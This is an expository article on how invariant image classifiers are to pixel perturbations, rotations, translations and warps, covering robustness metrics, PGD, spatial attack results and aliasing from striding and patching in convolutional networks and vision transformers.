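# Invariance of image classifiers to adversarial perturbations and spatial shifts

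## What invariance means for an image classifier and how it is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to labelled example pictures. A classifier should return the same label when the picture changes in a way that does not matter, such as when the camera moves slightly to the left. This property is called invariance. The classifier should also return a different label when the content changes. Researchers test invariance either by changing pictures at random or by having an adversary, usually a search algorithm, look for changes that make the classifier err. The two tests can give very different results for the same network, and both depend on which changes the tester allows.

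### Images, shifts and labels

For a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of $h$ by $w$ pixels as a vector with $hw$ entries, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 to 1. An image from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels, therefore has 784 entries. A colour image has three entries per pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 entries. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and a 224 by 224 crop of one has about 150,000 entries. The classifier is a function $f$ from such vectors to the labels $1, \dots, k$.

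Let $T$ be a transformation of the image $x$, such as a shift by two pixels. The classifier $f$ is invariant to a set of transformations if $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every $T$ in the set. Invariance depends on the set, since a classifier may be invariant to shifts of up to three pixels but not to small rotations.

Equivariance is a related property that matters for the inside of a network. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, defines a function $F$ as shift-equivariant if shifting the input shifts the output equally:

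$$F(\mathrm{Shift}(x)) = \mathrm{Shift}(F(x)).$$

The textbook *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) gives the general form of equivariance as $f(\rho(g)x) = \rho'(g)f(x)$, where $g$ is a transformation, $\rho(g)$ is its effect on the input and $\rho'(g)$ is its effect on the output. Invariance is the special case in which $\rho'(g)$ leaves the output unchanged. A program that outlines the objects in a picture should be equivariant, because the outlines should move when the objects move, whereas a program that only names the object should be invariant.

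Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image classification, combine the two. A convolutional layer slides the same small filter over every position of the image and records how strongly each position matches. The resulting feature map moves with the image, so the layer is equivariant (signal-processing books often confusingly call this "shift-invariance"). A final pooling step merges the map over all positions, discarding the position. In theory, these steps make the network invariant to shifts, but in practice it is not, mainly because networks also reduce the resolution of their feature maps between layers. *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (2026) still starts from the observation that these networks respond inconsistently to shifted inputs.

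Invariance alone doesn't make a classifier useful, since a program that returns "panda" for every picture is invariant to everything. Useful invariance means that the output stays the same when the true label does. Checking this requires a way to define the true label of any image, including images that no camera would take. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this the labelling oracle, $O$. It gives every possible image its correct label, or a "garbage" class if nobody could label it. In their experiments, they approximate the oracle with a group of people and accept a new label when more than 70% agree on it. The oracle also depends on the task, because turning an image upside down changes the correct label of a 6 to a 9 but doesn't change the label of a cat.

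A classifier $f$ that labels an image $x$ correctly can fail on an altered image $x'$ in two ways. Tramèr and colleagues call $x'$ a sensitivity-based adversarial example if the classifier's output changes but the true label $O$ does not, so that $f(x') \neq f(x)$ while $O(x') = O(x)$, and an invariance-based adversarial example if the true label changes but the output does not. They show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, while classifiers with too much built-in stability still return 3. Most research has tested only for sensitivity, probably in part because a computer can do the whole evaluation if the tester assumes that every sufficiently small change preserves the label. A test for excessive invariance needs people to look at the altered images.

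### The size of a change

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. A pixel perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ is a change added to the pixel values without moving the content of the image, and the usual measure of it is an Lp norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is the ordinary Euclidean length. As $p$ grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and in the limit the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the pixels that differ. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once however many of its three values change. The budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest perturbation size that the adversary may use. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, describe the set of all images within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original as a norm ball.

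The choice of norm can determine which of two changes to an image counts as larger. In a 28 by 28 image whose left half is black (0) and whose right half is white (1), moving the edge one column to the right changes 28 pixels by 1 each. The L-infinity norm of this change is 1, the largest possible, and the L2 norm is $\sqrt{28}$, or about 5.3. Changing every pixel by 0.3 instead, so that black becomes dark grey and white becomes light grey, gives a smaller L-infinity norm of 0.3 but a larger L2 norm of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$.

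The choice of norm therefore determines which changes a budget allows. An L-infinity budget of 0.3, one of those that Tramèr and colleagues use for digits, allows the adversary to grey the whole picture but not to move the edge by even one column, while an L2 budget of 6 allows the shift but not the greying. The same shift can produce a larger L2 distance in other images. If the picture consisted of black and white stripes one column wide, the shift would change all 784 pixels by 1. The L2 distance would be 28, the greatest possible between two images of this size, although a person would see the same stripes in almost the same place.

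### Robust accuracy and the attacks that estimate it

Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under the worst allowed change. If $A(x)$ is the set of all images that the adversary may substitute for $x$, and $y$ is the label of $x$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in A(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big].$$

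The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the classifier's label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum is therefore 1 only if the classifier is right on every member of $A(x)$, and a single error makes it 0 for that image. The expectation averages these minimums over images. The formula always compares $f(x')$ with the original label $y$, so keeping that label counts as correct even where a person would say that the content has changed.

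The same formula covers pixel perturbations and movements of the image, but with a different $A(x)$ for each, so a robust accuracy means little unless $A(x)$ is reported with it. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien and colleagues, 2022) compares the two, using an L-infinity ball around $x$ for pixel perturbations and every rotation and translation of $x$ up to stated limits for spatial attacks. The paper's digit classifier, trained against L-infinity perturbations, labelled 95.88% of MNIST test images correctly under a pixel attack but only 0.57% under the worst rotation and translation.

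Nobody can check every image in an L-infinity ball, so researchers search it. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the reference attack. It uses the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is high when the network with parameters $\theta$ gives a low score to the correct label. The attack starts at a random point in the ball and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel value the direction that raises the loss. It moves every value a small step $\alpha$ in that direction. If the result lies outside the ball, the projection $\Pi$ returns it to the nearest allowed point, and the procedure repeats:

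$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. For L-infinity the projection is trivial, since it only clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.

Adversarial training uses this search during training. At each step the attack perturbs the current training images, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. Mądry and colleagues write the goal as a minimum over a worst case:

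$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Their networks reached more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks in their tests. PGD could stop at a poor local maximum and miss a much worse perturbation elsewhere in the ball. To check for this, they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better, although they concede that it cannot exclude a rare, isolated maximum.

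An attack can only show that a bad perturbation exists, so robust accuracy measured by attack is an upper bound on the true value. The gap has often been large. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that proved weaker than reported when others attacked them properly. Computing the true value exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. The alternative to an attack is a certificate, a proof that no allowed change can alter the output.

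### Random shifts and chosen shifts

For shifts, researchers often report two simpler quantities, which compare the classifier's output with its own earlier output instead of the true label. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, write $T(x, \Delta)$ for the image $x$ shifted by $\Delta$ and define

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = f(T(x,\Delta))\}\big],$$

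$$\text{worst-case robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{\Delta} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) = f(T(x,\Delta))\}\Big].$$

The first formula uses a random shift, while the second uses the shift an adversary would choose. (Zhang uses a slight variant of consistency that compares two random shifts of the same image.) Worst-case robustness can never exceed consistency. Suppose eight one-pixel moves are available, and for one image in ten, exactly one of them changes the label. Consistency is then 98.75%, because a random move rarely happens to be the one that changes the label, but worst-case robustness is 90%. A classifier that returns the same wrong label at every position scores perfectly on both measures, so neither can replace accuracy.

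Experiments have found larger gaps between consistency and worst-case robustness. For ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, Shifman and Weiss report a consistency of 94.5% and a worst-case robustness of 86.5% for one-pixel shifts on ImageNet. At a shift size of nine pixels, the figures are 91.6% and 69.8%, presumably because the adversary has many more positions to choose from.

The result also depends on which output is tested. Shifman and Weiss repeat the test on the network's internal representation, the vector from which it derives the label, by checking whether the original and shifted images retrieve the same nearest neighbour among 1,300 images of the same class. For DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, worst-case robustness to one-pixel shifts is 93.5% for the label but 62.4% for the retrieved image. The retrieval test is severe because images of one class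 may be almost equally close to the original, in which case a tiny change can reverse their order, but it is relevant to systems that use the representation directly.

The difference between random and chosen changes is even larger for pixel perturbations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, which made them hardly readable, and still measured 51% accuracy. Perturbations computed for the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offer an explanation based on a weighted sum of pixels. With $n$ pixels and weights of average size $m$, an adversary who changes each pixel by $\varepsilon$ to match the sign of its weight moves the sum by $\varepsilon m n$.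 Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel. With 784 weights of equal size, they typically move the sum by about $28\,\varepsilon m$, one twenty-eighth as far as the adversary's changes.

A shift also needs a rule for the border, because the image loses a strip on one side and has a gap to fill on the other. In a circular shift, the pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge. Zhang uses circular shifts for CIFAR-10 because they lose no information, so any change in the output must come from the network. A crop shift moves a window within a larger image. Shifman and Weiss resize each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, cut out a 224 by 224 window and move the window by one pixel, so one column of the scene drops out and a new one comes in. This is close to what happens when a camera turns slightly. They keep only photographs in which the object stays fully visible,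 because otherwise the true label might change.

The two rules produce different images. In the half-black example, a crop shift to the right changes 28 pixels if the black area continues beyond the frame. A circular shift also brings a white column in at the left edge, so it changes 56 pixels and the L2 norm rises from 5.3 to about 7.5. A network provably invariant to circular shifts can still change its output under a one-pixel crop shift.

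### Why pixel norms became the default

Szegedy and colleagues found the first adversarial examples by searching for the perturbation $r$ with the smallest L2 norm such that $f(x + r)$ was a label of their choice and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. They assumed that imperceptibly small perturbations do not normally change an object's class, which was plainly true of the perturbations they found. Goodfellow and colleagues then argued for the L-infinity norm. Digital images often store each pixel value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every change is smaller than that.

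Both arguments concern very small perturbations, and neither is a claim that the norm measures similarity in general. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) explains that a rigorous definition of visual similarity would have to capture human perception, so researchers largely settled on a small Lp norm instead. The norm is convenient because a computer can evaluate it instantly and PGD can project onto the ball with very little computation. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, a behavioural study from 2019, found that 27 of 32 surveyed papers used pixel norms in their attacks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes an adversarial example as one with a very small $\|x - \tilde{x}\|$.

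Researchers who used these norms knew they had limits. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human judgement perfectly and left the search for a better one to others. Mądry and colleagues called broader notions of similarity an important direction for future work. The 2019 study tested people and found that pixel norms do not fit human perception for any $p$. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that the mismatch occurs in both directions, since a perturbation with a small norm can also change what people see.

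Gilmer and colleagues also object on practical grounds. They could not find a real system whose attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original. For instance, someone who illegally streams a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because the viewers do not mind. The norm is a poor guide even for an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed, because moving an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but, for most images, a large perturbation in any Lp norm.

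## Fooling a classifier with small rotations and translations

Engstrom and colleagues let the adversary rotate and translate the whole image instead of changing pixels within a norm bound. Their attack, released as a preprint in 2017 and published in 2019, has only three parameters, yet it reduced the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 classifier from 93% to 3%. They credit Fawzi and Frossard with first observing the weakness in 2015. Fawzi and Frossard computed the smallest transformation that fools a network and used it to compare architectures, while Engstrom and colleagues fixed the range of transformations in advance and studied how best to search it.

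### The transformation and its limits

The adversary chooses an angle $\theta$ and two shifts, $\delta u$ and $\delta v$. The attack rotates the image around its centre by $\theta$ and then translates it, so that a pixel at position $(u, v)$, measured from the centre, moves to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v.$$

Rotating a CIFAR-10 image by 30 degrees without any shift moves a pixel at the right-hand edge, 16 columns from the centre, to (13.9, 8), which is not a whole-numbered position. The attack therefore uses bilinear interpolation. For each pixel of the new image, the program finds the corresponding point in the original and averages the four pixels nearest to it, giving closer pixels more weight. If the point lies a quarter of a pixel to the right of one pixel and half a pixel below it, that pixel and the one beneath it each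 get a weight of 0.375, and their right-hand neighbours get 0.125 each. Interpolation also lets the program compute how the loss changes with the angle and the shifts, as a gradient search requires.

The attack rotates an image by up to 30 degrees either way and shifts it by up to roughly 10% of its size in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for 299-by-299 ImageNet images. Black pixels fill the areas left empty.

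Engstrom and colleagues chose these limits to keep the images visually similar, and they assume that the true label stays the same. This assumption is safe for photographs and nearly all digits. However, a 30-degree rotation is plainly visible, unlike the pixel perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found. The attack tests whether a classifier gives the same label after a change that people notice but consider irrelevant.

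### Three ways to search the range

As with PGD, the adversary looks for the transformation $T$ that gives the highest loss on the correct label $y$:

$$\max_{\delta u,\,\delta v,\,\theta} \; L\big(T(x; \delta u, \delta v, \theta),\, y\big).$$

Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches. The gradient search starts from random parameters and takes 200 steps in the direction that raises the loss, each step a hundredth of the parameter's range. The grid search tries every combination of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, $5 \times 5 \times 31 = 775$ transformations in all, and succeeds if any of them produces a wrong label. The worst-of-$k$ search draws $k$ transformations at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst. Only the gradient search needs access to the inside of the network, since the other two use only its outputs.

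They ran the searches on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on residual networks, a common convolutional design, for the other two datasets. The table gives the percentage of test images that Engstrom and colleagues' standard networks still labelled correctly.

| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
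| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8 | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3 | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 31.4 |

The grid search lowered accuracy by far the most on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, ten random draws reduced accuracy to 20%, while 200 gradient steps reduced it only to 63%, no lower than a single random draw did. Even the grid search can miss a transformation that would fool the network, since its shifts on ImageNet are 12 pixels apart. The accuracies it finds are therefore upper bounds on robust accuracy.

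On MNIST, a random transformation makes the network misclassify about 6% of digits, but roughly three digits in four have at least one transformation on the grid that fools it. If only 1% of the allowed transformations fool the network on a given image, ten random draws will miss all of them about 90% of the time. If 20% do, that chance falls to 11%.

The failures also cluster in certain images. If every CIFAR-10 image were equally likely to fail under a random transformation, ten draws would leave accuracy below 1%, rather than the actual 20%. Engstrom and colleagues counted the errors on the grid and found that only a few transformations fooled the classifier on most images, while a significant fraction of images failed on a fifth of the grid or more.

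Rotations reduced accuracy more than translations did. Under the grid search, accuracy with translations alone was 90% on MNIST, 66% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet. With rotations alone, it was 71%, 25% and 45%. This may be partly because the rotation limit lets pixels move farther. A rotation by 30 degrees moves the edge pixel in the earlier example by 8.3 pixels, while the largest shift in one direction is 3 pixels. Another likely reason is that standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet includes randomly cropped images, which show the network the same object in different positions. When Engstrom and colleagues trained without random crops, accuracy under the worst translation fell from 66% to 46% on CIFAR-10 and from 60% to 45% on ImageNet.

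Combining rotations and translations causes failures that neither causes alone. On MNIST, the network misclassifies at most 39% of digits under rotations alone or translations alone, and that maximum assumes no digit fails under both. The combined grid fools the network on 74%, so at least a third of all digits fail only when rotated and translated together, and testing the two separately would miss them.

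These results are for undefended networks. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and translations of each picture considerably raises accuracy under the grid search, as does taking a vote among the network's predictions for several transformed copies of a picture.

### Why gradient steps fail

Gradient steps work well for pixel perturbations. When Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from different points, it always ended at maxima with similar loss. To find out why the same method fails for rotations and translations, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of a few random images against the angle and the horizontal shift. They found many separate peaks, most of them low. A gradient search stops at the nearest peak, even if the network fails badly a few degrees away. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but large parts of the loss surface are flat, so the search has no slope to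 follow.

The angles that fool the ImageNet network are scattered in the same way. The network may mislabel a picture at one angle, label it correctly at a slightly larger angle, and mislabel it again at a larger angle still. Correct labels at the two extreme rotations therefore don't guarantee correct labels at the angles between them.

Engstrom and colleagues suspect that low peaks in the loss trap the attack because it has so few parameters to adjust. A pixel attack on a CIFAR-10 image can adjust thousands of values, and it gets stuck only if no small change to any combination of them raises the loss. A rotation and translation attack has only three parameters, so it has far fewer ways off a low peak. This explanation is plausible, but the handful of plots behind it doesn't prove it.

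The small number of parameters also allows a remedy, which is to try a dense sample of the whole range of rotations and translations. This is impossible for pixel changes, because a grid with only two values per pixel would contain $2^{784}$ versions of a single MNIST digit, or about $10^{236}$.

The choice of search is therefore critical when evaluating a defence. Someone who tested the standard CIFAR-10 network with the gradient attack alone would report a robust accuracy of 63% when the true value is at most 3%. Engstrom and colleagues raise the same doubt about a gradient-based method that Kanbak and colleagues published in 2018, because nobody knows how close its results come to the true worst case.

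### Lost content and black borders

Rotating or shifting a picture pushes part of it out of the frame, so a classifier might fail because some of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation could remove anything, and trained new networks on the padded images. The grid search still reduced accuracy from 92% to 7% on CIFAR-10 and from 74% to 15% on ImageNet, so lost content cannot explain the failures.

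The ImageNet figure is lower than the 31% that the grid left without the canvas, even though the padded pictures lose none of their content. The canvas may have created a new weakness. The network was trained on pictures inside a fairly regular black frame, and any movement displaces that frame. The results for translations alone fit this explanation, since the worst translation left 60% accuracy without the canvas and only 28% with it.

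Black corners are themselves an unusual sight in a photograph, so a second control filled the gaps with a mirror image of the adjoining part of the picture. On CIFAR-10 the grid search left 5% accuracy with mirrored filling and 8% with black filling. (The main results give 3% for what appears to be the same black-filled test. The paper does not explain the difference, but all three figures are a collapse from 93%.)

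The filling does matter for networks trained on rotated and translated images. One such network, trained on random transformations with black filling, kept 60% accuracy under the grid search but only 41% when the test used mirrored filling, so some of what it had learned was evidently specific to black borders.

### Smooth warps

A rotation moves every pixel according to one rule. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave the adversary much more freedom by letting each pixel move separately. Their attack, stAdv, computes a flow field $f$, which assigns a small displacement $(\Delta u, \Delta v)$ to every pixel of the new image. The pixel takes its value from the original image at the displaced position:

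$$x_{\text{adv}}(u, v) = x(u + \Delta u,\; v + \Delta v),$$

with bilinear interpolation wherever the position falls between pixels. An MNIST digit has 1,568 such parameters and a 299 by 299 photograph has about 179,000, compared with three for a rotation and translation.

If the pixels could move anywhere, the attack could scramble the picture completely. Xiao and colleagues discourage this with a penalty. The attack minimises

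$$L_{\text{adv}}(x, f) + \tau L_{\text{flow}}(f).$$

In their experiments, the first term measures how far the score of the class that the adversary wants lies behind the highest score of any other class. It falls to zero as soon as the wanted class catches up, so from then on only the second term pushes the search. This term adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels $p$ and $q$:

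$$L_{\text{flow}}(f) = \sum_{p} \sum_{q \in \mathcal{N}(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u^{(p)} - \Delta u^{(q)})^2 + (\Delta v^{(p)} - \Delta v^{(q)})^2}.$$

The weight $\tau$ controls how strongly distortion is penalized, and Xiao and colleagues used 0.05 in their main experiments. The penalty limits how unevenly the picture stretches but sets no maximum on how far anything moves, although they describe it as keeping the spatial movement small. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a flow in which all vectors are the same has no total variation. Moving the entire picture ten pixels to the left therefore adds no penalty, whereas moving two neighbouring pixels in opposite directions adds a large one.

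The smoothness penalty makes the results harder to compare with other attacks, because robust accuracy requires a fixed set of allowed images and a penalty does not define one. The attack can distort an image by any amount if the gain is large enough. *Pareto Adversarial Robustness* (2021) avoids this by replacing the penalty with a fixed bound on the flow, just as $\varepsilon$ bounds a pixel perturbation.

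The attack made undefended networks return the adversary's chosen label in more than 99.9% of cases on MNIST and about 99% on CIFAR-10. It searches by following gradients, a method that failed with rotations. Its success is consistent with the idea that gradient search needs many parameters to adjust, although the two attacks also differ in which distortions they allow.

The displacements concentrate around the edges of objects. In one photograph, the attack changed a network's answer from "mountain bike" to "goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat", and nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike even though other objects were in view. Digits needed much stronger warping than photographs, with an average displacement on MNIST more than ten times that on CIFAR-10. The amount also varied widely from one digit to the next.

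To test whether people notice the warping, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online workers an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the warped version in 47% of 2,740 trials, where perfect realism would give 50%. This is good evidence that the warps are hard to see at a glance. The workers did not name the object, so the study does not directly test whether people would give both versions the same label, but it seems very likely that they would, because the distortions are so slight.

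Adversarial training against pixel perturbations only partly protected the networks from the warps. Across five networks and three versions of such training, the warps still succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases, while the pixel attacks succeeded in 1% to 23%. This comparison somewhat favors the warps, because the networks had been trained on the kind of perturbation that the pixel attacks use. The warps' success rate also depends on $\tau$, and a lower penalty for distortion would presumably raise it.

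Blurring the warped images with a 3-by-3-pixel averaging filter restored the correct label for only 45% to 50% of the CIFAR-10 images. When the adversary accounted for the filter while computing the warp, the attack again succeeded almost every time.

### Tests of current encoders

The networks in these experiments are now old. Many current systems rely on large encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector of features that other programs can use. CLIP, for example, learned from pairs of images and captions, and can classify an image by comparing its features with those of a short text naming each class. The original test searched for the worst combination of a rotation of up to 30 degrees and a translation of up to 10% of the image size. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this test on a large encoder like CLIP.

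*When Surfaces Lie* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents the closest recent attack, which warps images to imitate wrinkles in paper or cloth. The attack adds up waves around randomly placed centres to form an uneven surface, then displaces the image according to the surface's slope and brightens or darkens it according to the height. A genetic algorithm tries many settings, keeps the best and recombines them with random changes. The attack needs only the network's output scores. Like stAdv, it has no fixed limit on distortion. Once a candidate has changed the label, the algorithm selects versions that two automatic measures rate as more similar to the original.

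Hu and colleagues ran the attack on four CLIP models with 300 photographs and report a consistent loss of accuracy. Large-scale training has evidently not removed the weakness to warps. Because brightness also changed, geometry may not account for all of the loss.

Other recent tests apply fixed or random transformations. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested every network on the same transformed ImageNet pictures. Rotation reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 80.3% to 67.7%, and of ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, from 83.8% to 75.4%. Translation by cropping reduced their accuracy to 72.6% and 78.1%, respectively. The preprint still contains a reminder to check the name of a metric, so its figures may change. The newer network did better in both tests, but each picture received only one version of each transformation, so these results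 correspond to the random draws of Engstrom and colleagues, not to their grid.

*What DINO saw* (2026) measured how well the features of DINOv2, the encoder trained on unlabelled images, separate the objects in a picture. The score, the average overlap between the predicted and true outlines, was 0.762 for unaltered pictures, 0.760 after a circular shift and 0.456 after a 90-degree rotation. The test undoes the transformation on the features before scoring them, so it measures equivariance rather than invariance. The rotation was also three times the limit in the original attack.

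In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated images of letters and other written characters and compared the features before and after for four encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. The features stayed very similar up to about 30 degrees and then became less similar, most sharply for DINOv2. This is mildly encouraging, but similar features do not guarantee the same label, because a tiny change can push an image across a nearby boundary between two classes.

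Broader robustness tests tend to omit rotations and translations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests 36 vision models on six categories of attack, including geometric masks and artistic renditions, but does not search over rotations or translations. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies nine common edits to CLIP and DINOv2, including JPEG compression and artificial fog, but no rotations or translations.

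The missing worst-case figures cannot be estimated from the random ones. In the original experiments, the standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks had almost the same accuracy under a random transformation (61% and 63%), but their accuracy fell to 3% and 31% under the worst transformation the grid search found for each image. Computation is unlikely to be the obstacle to running the search again, since the full grid on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 39 million evaluations, a modest number for a laboratory that trains such encoders.

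## Why a one-pixel shift can change the output, and network designs that prevent it

A one-pixel shift is within the range that Engstrom and colleagues allowed their adversary, and people hardly notice it. It still changes the output of many image classifiers, including convolutional networks, whose layers process every position in an image the same way. The main cause is that these networks discard values when they reduce the resolution of their feature maps. Researchers have designed networks that avoid this problem, some of which provably return the same output after any circular shift by whole pixels. The proofs do not cover crop shifts, which are closer to what a moving camera produces.

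### Convolution, striding and aliasing

A convolutional layer computes a weighted sum of neighbouring values at every position. For a one-dimensional signal $x$ and a filter with weights $w$, the output is

$$y(n) = \sum_k w(k)\,x(n+k).$$

Shifting the signal one step to the left gives $x'(n) = x(n+1)$. The new output is $\sum_k w(k)\,x(n+1+k) = y(n+1)$, which is the old output shifted one step to the left, so the layer is equivariant. If the network then averages the output over all positions (global average pooling), a circular shift leaves the average unchanged.

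Most networks keep the output at only some positions. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second value, which saves memory and computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. If the layer keeps $y(0), y(2), y(4)$ and so on before a one-pixel shift, it keeps $y(1), y(3), y(5)$ and so on afterward, and these two sets of values can differ.

Max-pooling, a common way to reduce resolution, replaces each group of neighbouring values with the largest of them. Pooling the signal 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 in pairs gives 0 1 0 1. A circular shift one step to the left turns the signal into 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0. Every pair now contains a 1, so pooling gives 1 1 1 1. The average of the pooled values doubles from 0.5 to 1, although the signal has only moved.

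In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) treat this kind of pooling as two operations. The first takes the larger of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 for the original signal. This operation is equivariant. The second keeps every other value. Counting positions from zero, the even positions hold 0 1 0 1 and the odd positions hold 1 1 1 1. The shift moves the odd values into the even positions, so the subsampling alone causes the change.

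The example also shows aliasing. The sequence 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 has an average of 0.75 and an alternating component that is −0.25 at even positions and +0.25 at odd ones. (The remainder averages to zero over either set of positions.) If only the even values are kept, the alternating component is indistinguishable from a constant of −0.25, so the average becomes 0.5. If only the odd values are kept, the average becomes 1.

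The sampling theorem gives the general condition for avoiding this. Samples determine the signal between them only if the sampling frequency is at least twice the highest frequency in the signal. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, show why this condition is enough for invariance. If a feature map $r$ meets it, every value is a weighted sum of the samples $r(x_i)$, with weights $B$ that depend only on distance:

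$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\,r(x_i).$$

Summing this over all positions $x$ gives $K \sum_i r(x_i)$, where $K$ is a constant. The sum of the samples is therefore proportional to the sum of the whole feature map, which a shift does not change.

Ordinary networks do not enforce the condition, and their strides multiply from layer to layer. Azulay and Weiss give the combined stride of InceptionResNetV2, a deep convolutional network, as 60. They therefore expect exact invariance only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one in 3,600 possible translations.

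### Borders, patches and positions

A filter at the edge of an image needs values from beyond the edge, and networks usually supply zeros. A filter that subtracts each value's left neighbour from it should return all zeros on a uniform white row, 1 1 1 1. With a zero added at the left end, it returns 1 0 0 0, which marks an edge that is not in the image. The next layer combines this value with its neighbours, so the effect of the border spreads inwards. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that border effects can destroy invariance even in a network that never subsamples. To exclude these effects from their main tests, they use circular padding, which takes the missing values from the opposite edge.

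Vision transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, reduce resolution much more abruptly. A standard vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector called a token. Michaeli and Soudry (2025) explain in *Alias-Free ViT* that this is the same as a convolution with a stride of 16. A shift by 16 pixels moves each patch's contents into the next patch, but a shift by one pixel changes the contents of every patch. When Shifman and Weiss moved a crop window sideways across a photograph of a black widow, the probability that DINOv2 gave to the correct label rose and fell repeatedly. They attribute this to the non-overlapping patches.

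The transformer then adds to each token a positional encoding, a vector that depends on where the patch lies in the image. Without these encodings, the network could not tell one arrangement of the patches from another. But they also mean that even a shift by exactly 16 pixels can change the output, because each patch's contents then get a different encoding. Relative encodings, which depend only on the distance between two patches, remove this problem for shifts by whole patches but not for shifts by single pixels.

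### How often one pixel changes the output

Azulay and Weiss made one small change to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and counted how often each convolutional network's top label changed. They did not search for changes that would fool the networks. In one test, they shrank each photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random position in a black 224 by 224 frame and moved it by one pixel. In the comparison for which they give exact figures, the label changed for 11% to 29% of photographs, depending on the network. The often-quoted figure of 30% comes from this result.

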